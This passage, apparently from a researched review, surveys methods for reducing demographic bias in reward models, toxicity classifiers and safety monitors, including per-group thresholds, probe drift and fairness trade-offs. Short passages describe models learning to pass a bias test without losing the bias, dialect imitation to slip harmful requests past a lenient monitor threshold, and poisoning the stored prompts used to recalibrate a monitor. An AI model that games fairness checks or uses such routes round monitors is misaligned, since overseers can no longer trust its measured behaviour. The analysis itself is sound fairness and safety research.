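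They trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of conversations in which more than 1,500 people rated chatbots' answers and reported their own demographics. They then used the reward models to choose answers in BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. The right answer to BBQ's ambiguous questions is that nobody can tell. The table gives bias scores on those questions, where 0 means no bias.

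| Base model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Equal within an attribute such as age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

No model's accuracy fell by more than 1.9 percentage points. The equalized odds version helped least, perhaps because it conditions on whether the reward model's own ranking was right and not on a true label. A more serious problem is that the first column shows the original language models, not reward models trained on PRISM without a constraint, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training.

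Choi and colleagues also prove that a chat model trained with a fair reward is itself fair, apart from a small error. Part of that error shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's size, so that part is about ten times larger when the smallest group has 100 examples than when it has 10,000. They also prove that training can increase a gap between groups by at most √(2 × KL), where KL measures how far the chat model has moved from its starting point. At a KL of 0.5 this limit equals 1, the largest gap possible, so it rules nothing out for a model that has moved further.

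### Repairing a finished reward model

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, first audited nine existing reward models on PRISM. They measured how often each model preferred the same answer as the participant, then calculated the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement. The gap was 3.5 to 8.4 percentage points for ethnicity and 0.8 to 5.6 for gender. It reached 16.1 points for religion, but this kind of gap tends to be larger when there are many small groups, so the comparison may exaggerate the importance of religion.

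To repair a reward model, they had language models answer controversial questions as members of different groups. They then fine-tuned the reward model to give the paired answers equal scores, while keeping its weights θ close to the original ones, θ₀:

(1 − λ) × average of (r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂))² + λ × |θ − θ₀|²

If λ were 0, a useless model that gave every answer the same score would be a perfect solution. The researchers tried several values of λ on two reward models.

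| | Gemma 2B: before | Gemma 2B: after | Llama 3B: before | Llama 3B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement gap (points) | 5.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Accuracy on chat | 94.4% | 88.8% | 91.6% | 81.8% |
| Accuracy on difficult chat | 40.8% | 37.8% | 84.9% | 73.9% |
| Accuracy on safety | 49.9% | 45.4% | 92.7% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy on reasoning | 76.4% | 71.1% | 94.5% | 86.1% |

Li and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as slight, but the Llama model's error rate on reasoning rose from 5.5% to 13.9%. The lost accuracy may explain some of the gain in fairness, because a model that scored answers at random would agree with every group half the time and have no gap. The Llama model's average lead over guessing shrank by about a fifth. If that lead had shrunk by the same proportion for every group, the gap would have fallen from 5.5 to about 4.3 points. It fell to 3.1, so the repair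 seems to have done more than add errors. The researchers picked the best λ using the test data, so a new test would probably show a smaller benefit.

Two groups' perspectives also may not always deserve equal scores, since one answer might contain a false claim and the other not. The repair needs pairs of answers labeled by group, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs may be unavailable because of privacy or cost.

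### Training on both versions of a prompt

Demir and colleagues' reward model favored answers tailored to the race or gender in a prompt. They changed how a chat model learns from the reward model's scores, using pairs of prompts that differ only in a word such as "Black" or "White", and left the reward model itself unchanged.

One of their methods, Response Matching, penalizes differences between the next-word probabilities that the chat model produces for the two prompts. Another, Reward Symmetrization, scores each answer under both prompts and uses the average. The two scores don't have to be close. An answer that scores 10 for one group and 2 for the other averages 6, so it ranks above an answer that scores 5 for both.

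The most successful method uses the same prompt to score the answers written for different groups. For a woman and a man, a program changes "he" to "she" in the man's answers, the reward model scores both sets under the woman's prompt, and training narrows the gap between the two average scores. The method then does the same under the man's prompt. Scoring both sets under one prompt keeps the reward model's constant bonus for White and male prompts from being mistaken for a difference between the answers.

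All the correction methods kept most of the gain in helpfulness from ordinary reward training. Demir and colleagues report that the methods also slowed the growth of bias, but none stopped it, and the chat model never regained the consistency it had before reward training. When the researchers added prompts where race or gender is relevant, the gap in yes-or-no decisions grew as much with the corrections as without them.

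Three language models judged the open-ended answers, and the single-prompt method scored best. But each judge saw only one answer at a time and had to imagine the matching answer for the other group. The judges agreed only modestly beyond chance (an average weighted kappa of 0.26), although averaging over many answers reduces the noise.

### Earlier attempts with toxicity classifiers

Researchers had already encountered several of these difficulties with toxicity classifiers. Zhou, Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on 86,000 labeled tweets and tried to stop them from relying on swear words or dialect (*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, 2021).

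One approach trains the full classifier alongside a small model that sees only the unwanted cue. The full classifier then gains little by relearning what the small model already predicts, and the researchers discard the small model after training. For swear words, this reduced false flags on harmless tweets containing them from 65% to 44%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, and false flags on tweets that merely mentioned a minority group rose from 10.2% to 14.0%. For dialect, the method reduced false flags on AAE tweets only from 16.8% to 16.1%.

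Another approach was to train the classifier on a third of the tweets, chosen by how easily a model learned them. The idea is that a model can often get easy examples right with a shortcut, such as treating a swear word as proof of abuse.

The researchers also tried correcting the labels by having GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label from toxic to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average. Relabeling reduced false flags on AAE to 12.7%, the lowest rate of any method tested. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and the share of toxic tweets caught, fell by 0.7 points. That small drop may not mean the classifier got worse, because the test labels came from the same biased process. Zhou,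 Sap and colleagues warn against using GPT-3 this way in practice, since it had probably seen little AAE and may add toxic language.

### Separate thresholds for each group

An operator can also give each group its own threshold without changing the scores or retraining the model, as *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026) describes. In the earlier example, group B's harmless texts scored 0.3 standard deviations higher than group A's, so a shared threshold flagged 2% of group A's harmless texts and 4% of group B's. Raising group B's threshold by 0.3 standard deviations makes both rates 2%.

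The effect on missed abuse depends on why the scores differ. If group B's harmful texts also score 0.3 higher, the new threshold gives both groups the same miss rate. If they score the same as group A's, group B's miss rate rises from 10% to 16%. One threshold per group can generally equalize only one of the two error rates, so an operator has to choose which one to equalize or make some borderline decisions at random.

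The most accurate rule for equalizing flag rates moves the smaller group's threshold more than the larger group's. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) gives the thresholds for two groups as ½ + t/(2p₁) and ½ − t/(2p₀), where p₁ and p₀ are the groups' shares of the population and t is the size of the correction. With t = 0.05, a group that makes up 20% of the population gets a threshold of 0.625, and the other group gets 0.469.

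Adjusting thresholds can't fix a reward model whose scores train a chat model directly. Choi and colleagues point out that it changes decisions but not scores.

#### Knowing who belongs to which group

To set the thresholds, the operator needs examples labeled with both the correct verdict and the group. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) describes a method for adjusting the outputs of language models that operators can reach only through an online service, but the method also starts from such examples. To apply the thresholds, the operator also has to know or guess the group behind each new message.

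Even imperfect guesses about a writer's group could reduce over-flagging. If the operator correctly identifies 80% of group B's texts and 90% of group A's, the false-positive rates would be about 2.4% for group B and 1.9% for group A, instead of 4% and 2%. But the errors are unlikely to be random. If the operator guesses from dialect, members of group B who write in SAE get no benefit, though they may not need it. Anyone could also imitate the dialect to get a harmful request past the more lenient threshold.

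Collecting or inferring users' race creates a privacy risk. A company that inferred race would have to store sensitive guesses about people who never chose to disclose theirs. European Union data protection law restricts the processing of data about racial or ethnic origin.

Separate thresholds also mean that two people with the same score can get different outcomes because of their group. Lawyers call this disparate treatment. Separate thresholds use it to reduce disparate impact, which is the unequal effect of a neutral rule. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests, which could cover a model that scores job applicants. That ban doesn't apply to a chatbot's safety monitor, where the law is less clear.

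#### Thresholds that drift

A carefully chosen threshold can also stop working when the developer updates the model being monitored. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained activation probes, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then updated the underlying model. Across 18 tests on 16 public updates, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the tests and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

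The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, and the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058 in these tests. An operator who checked only the ranking would not have noticed a problem. Raising every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged but pushes more harmless prompts over a fixed threshold.

Shire and Kim corrected the false-positive rate by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and setting a new threshold. In the nine tests from the study's first phase, this returned the rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, with no new labels. But if an attacker replaced 1% of the stored prompts with well-chosen harmful ones, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

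The experiment didn't compare demographic groups, but an update could shift their scores by different amounts. Suppose each group has its own threshold, set to flag 1% of its harmless texts, and an update raises group A's scores by 0.5 standard deviations and group B's by 0.8. The thresholds would then flag about 3% of group A's harmless texts and 6% of group B's. To correct this, the operator would need a separate set of stored prompts for each group. Those sets would have to be large, because with 1,000 prompts a 1% threshold depends on only the ten highest scores.

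### When fairness goals conflict

Some disagreements about a tool's fairness come from arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined a dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct, because of this identity:

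FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false-positive rate, FNR is the false-negative rate, and p is the base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of flags that are correct.

Suppose a monitor has a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% in each of two groups of 10,000 texts. In the group where 10% of texts are harmful, it catches 800 of the 1,000 harmful texts. A precision of 80% means one false flag for every four correct ones, so it also wrongly flags 200 of the 9,000 harmless texts, or 2.2%. In the group where 5% of texts are harmful, it catches 400 of the 500 harmful texts and wrongly flags 100 of the 9,500 harmless ones, or 1.1%. No threshold can make these false-positive rates equal while precision stays at 80% and the miss rate at 20% in both groups.

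In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If precision and miss rates were equal for the two groups, the identity implies that the false-positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of White reoffenders.

When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool can't have the same precision, false-positive rate and miss rate for every group. In the first worked example, groups A and C had the same error rates, but 70% of the monitor's flags were right for group A and 83% for group C. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) proves that a shared threshold can't equalize precision in general, even if a given score means the same chance of harm in every group.

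The conflict disappears if the tool makes no errors or if the base rates are equal, as they were for groups A and B. If biased labels caused the difference in base rates, correcting them may also remove the conflict. Counterfactual tests avoid the conflict too.

Even when base rates differ, the conflict may matter less in practice. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023) show in *The Possibility of Fairness* that many models can satisfy several fairness criteria at once if people accept small differences instead of exact equality. For monitors, the operator's definition of "small" matters a great deal. False-positive rates of 2.2% and 1.1% differ by only 1.1 percentage points, but one group gets twice as many false flags per harmless text.

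### Small cost, or learning the test

One view is that developers can cut most measured gaps with little loss in performance and should do so now. The constraints on reward training lowered accuracy by at most two points, and the activation edits worked in hiring scenarios far more complex than the synthetic data used to create them. A person whose harmless message now gets through benefits whether or not the correction removed the underlying cause. If another cue later reveals another gap, developers can measure and correct that too. Waiting to correct a tool until someone fully understands its bias would leave today's users with the worse version.

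The opposing view is that training a tool to pass a bias test improves its score without removing the underlying bias. Training tends to make the easiest changes that lower the measured gap, so a model can learn to respond differently to the words "Black" and "woman" without changing how it responds to African American English, such as "I be workin". Human-feedback training had this limitation in Hofmann and colleagues' dialect experiments. Training judges on controlled examples of known biases, as Zhou, Huang and colleagues propose, could have it too. A good score may even do harm by giving the operator a reason to stop looking for bias.

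These views predict different results for a cue that the correction never used. To test them, researchers can correct a tool using one cue, such as stated race, and measure the gap before and after for both that cue and another, such as dialect. They also need a version of the tool that went through the same training without the correction. If the gap shrinks for both cues, the correction has affected something they share, but if it shrinks only for the first, the tool has only learned to handle the cue used to correct it.

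### Correcting one cue and measuring another

Several studies provide some indirect evidence by comparing how finished models respond to different cues. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) measured how often models decided in favor of people from various groups, minus how often they decided against them. In most models, this difference was lower when a name suggested the group than when the prompt stated it. Models that had learned to be careful around group labels would behave this way.

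*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) replaced the group labels in stereotype questions with characteristics associated with those groups. Open-weight models were more biased with these implicit cues than with labels. With neutral characteristics, they answered at least 93% of questions correctly, so the change in format doesn't explain the difference. But three closed models had nearly identical scores with both kinds of cue, so the gap isn't inevitable.

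For German dialects, the pattern was reversed. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found more bias when the prompt said that someone spoke a dialect than when the person's text was in it. All the models associated dialect speakers more strongly with being uneducated when the prompt labeled them as such. Developers may have trained their models to be careful about race but not about regional speech.

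None of these comparisons shows what a particular correction did, but the experiments by Zhou, Sap and colleagues come closer. The researchers corrected their classifiers, then ran them on 12,000 tweets from people who had reported their race in a survey. The first two columns of the table cover tweets that annotators had labeled harmless, and the last three cover the survey participants' tweets, which had no toxicity labels.

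| Classifier | Flagged: mentions of minority groups | Flagged: AAE | Flagged: White authors | Flagged: Black authors | Gap by race (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.2% | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 5.4 |
| Trained on hard examples | 6.3% | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 5.3 |
| Trained on easy examples | 5.9% | 19.5% | 8.5% | 16.3% | 7.8 |
| Trained on corrected labels | not reported | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 3.7 |

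The classifier trained on hard examples seems to have become more lenient overall rather than fairer. It flagged fewer harmless AAE tweets, but its flag rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points for both groups, which left the racial gap almost unchanged. General leniency seems a simpler explanation for this result than the second view. An audit that measured only false flags on AAE tweets would have counted the change as a success.

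The classifier trained on easy examples had the lowest rate of false flags on mentions of minority groups but the highest on AAE, and the racial gap grew by nearly half. A developer who compared classifiers only on identity terms would have chosen the worst one for Black authors.

Correcting the labels reduced false flags on AAE and narrowed the racial gap by about a third, mostly because the tool flagged fewer tweets from Black authors. This is some evidence that a correction can carry over to a cue it didn't use, at least when it changes the labels the tool learned the bias from. The two cues are closely related, though, since many Black authors in the survey probably wrote some of their tweets in AAE. The sample is also small. If Black participants' share of the tweets matched their share of the survey, only about 1,100 tweets came from Black authors, and each gap has a standard error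 of about one point.

Li and colleagues' repair provides a different kind of support. They trained on answers that language models had written on behalf of each group, yet the gap in agreement with real participants also shrank. Training and testing differed more in the measure than in the cue, because both relied on known group membership.

In Demir and colleagues' experiments, a correction called Response Matching did well on tests that required a choice between fixed answers, but much worse when the chat model wrote freely, even with the same cue. When asked how to reach a long-term savings goal, the chat model told a White user that race had no bearing on it. It also told a Black user that race doesn't decide financial success, but then recommended Black-led financial institutions and churches.

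Names are a natural cue to test next because the word-swapping program used in this training doesn't change them. The researchers ran BBQ with names as well as labels, but the results don't show which of the two views is right, because every trained model was less biased than the starting model with both cues. That includes the model trained without correction, which scored worst when it wrote freely.
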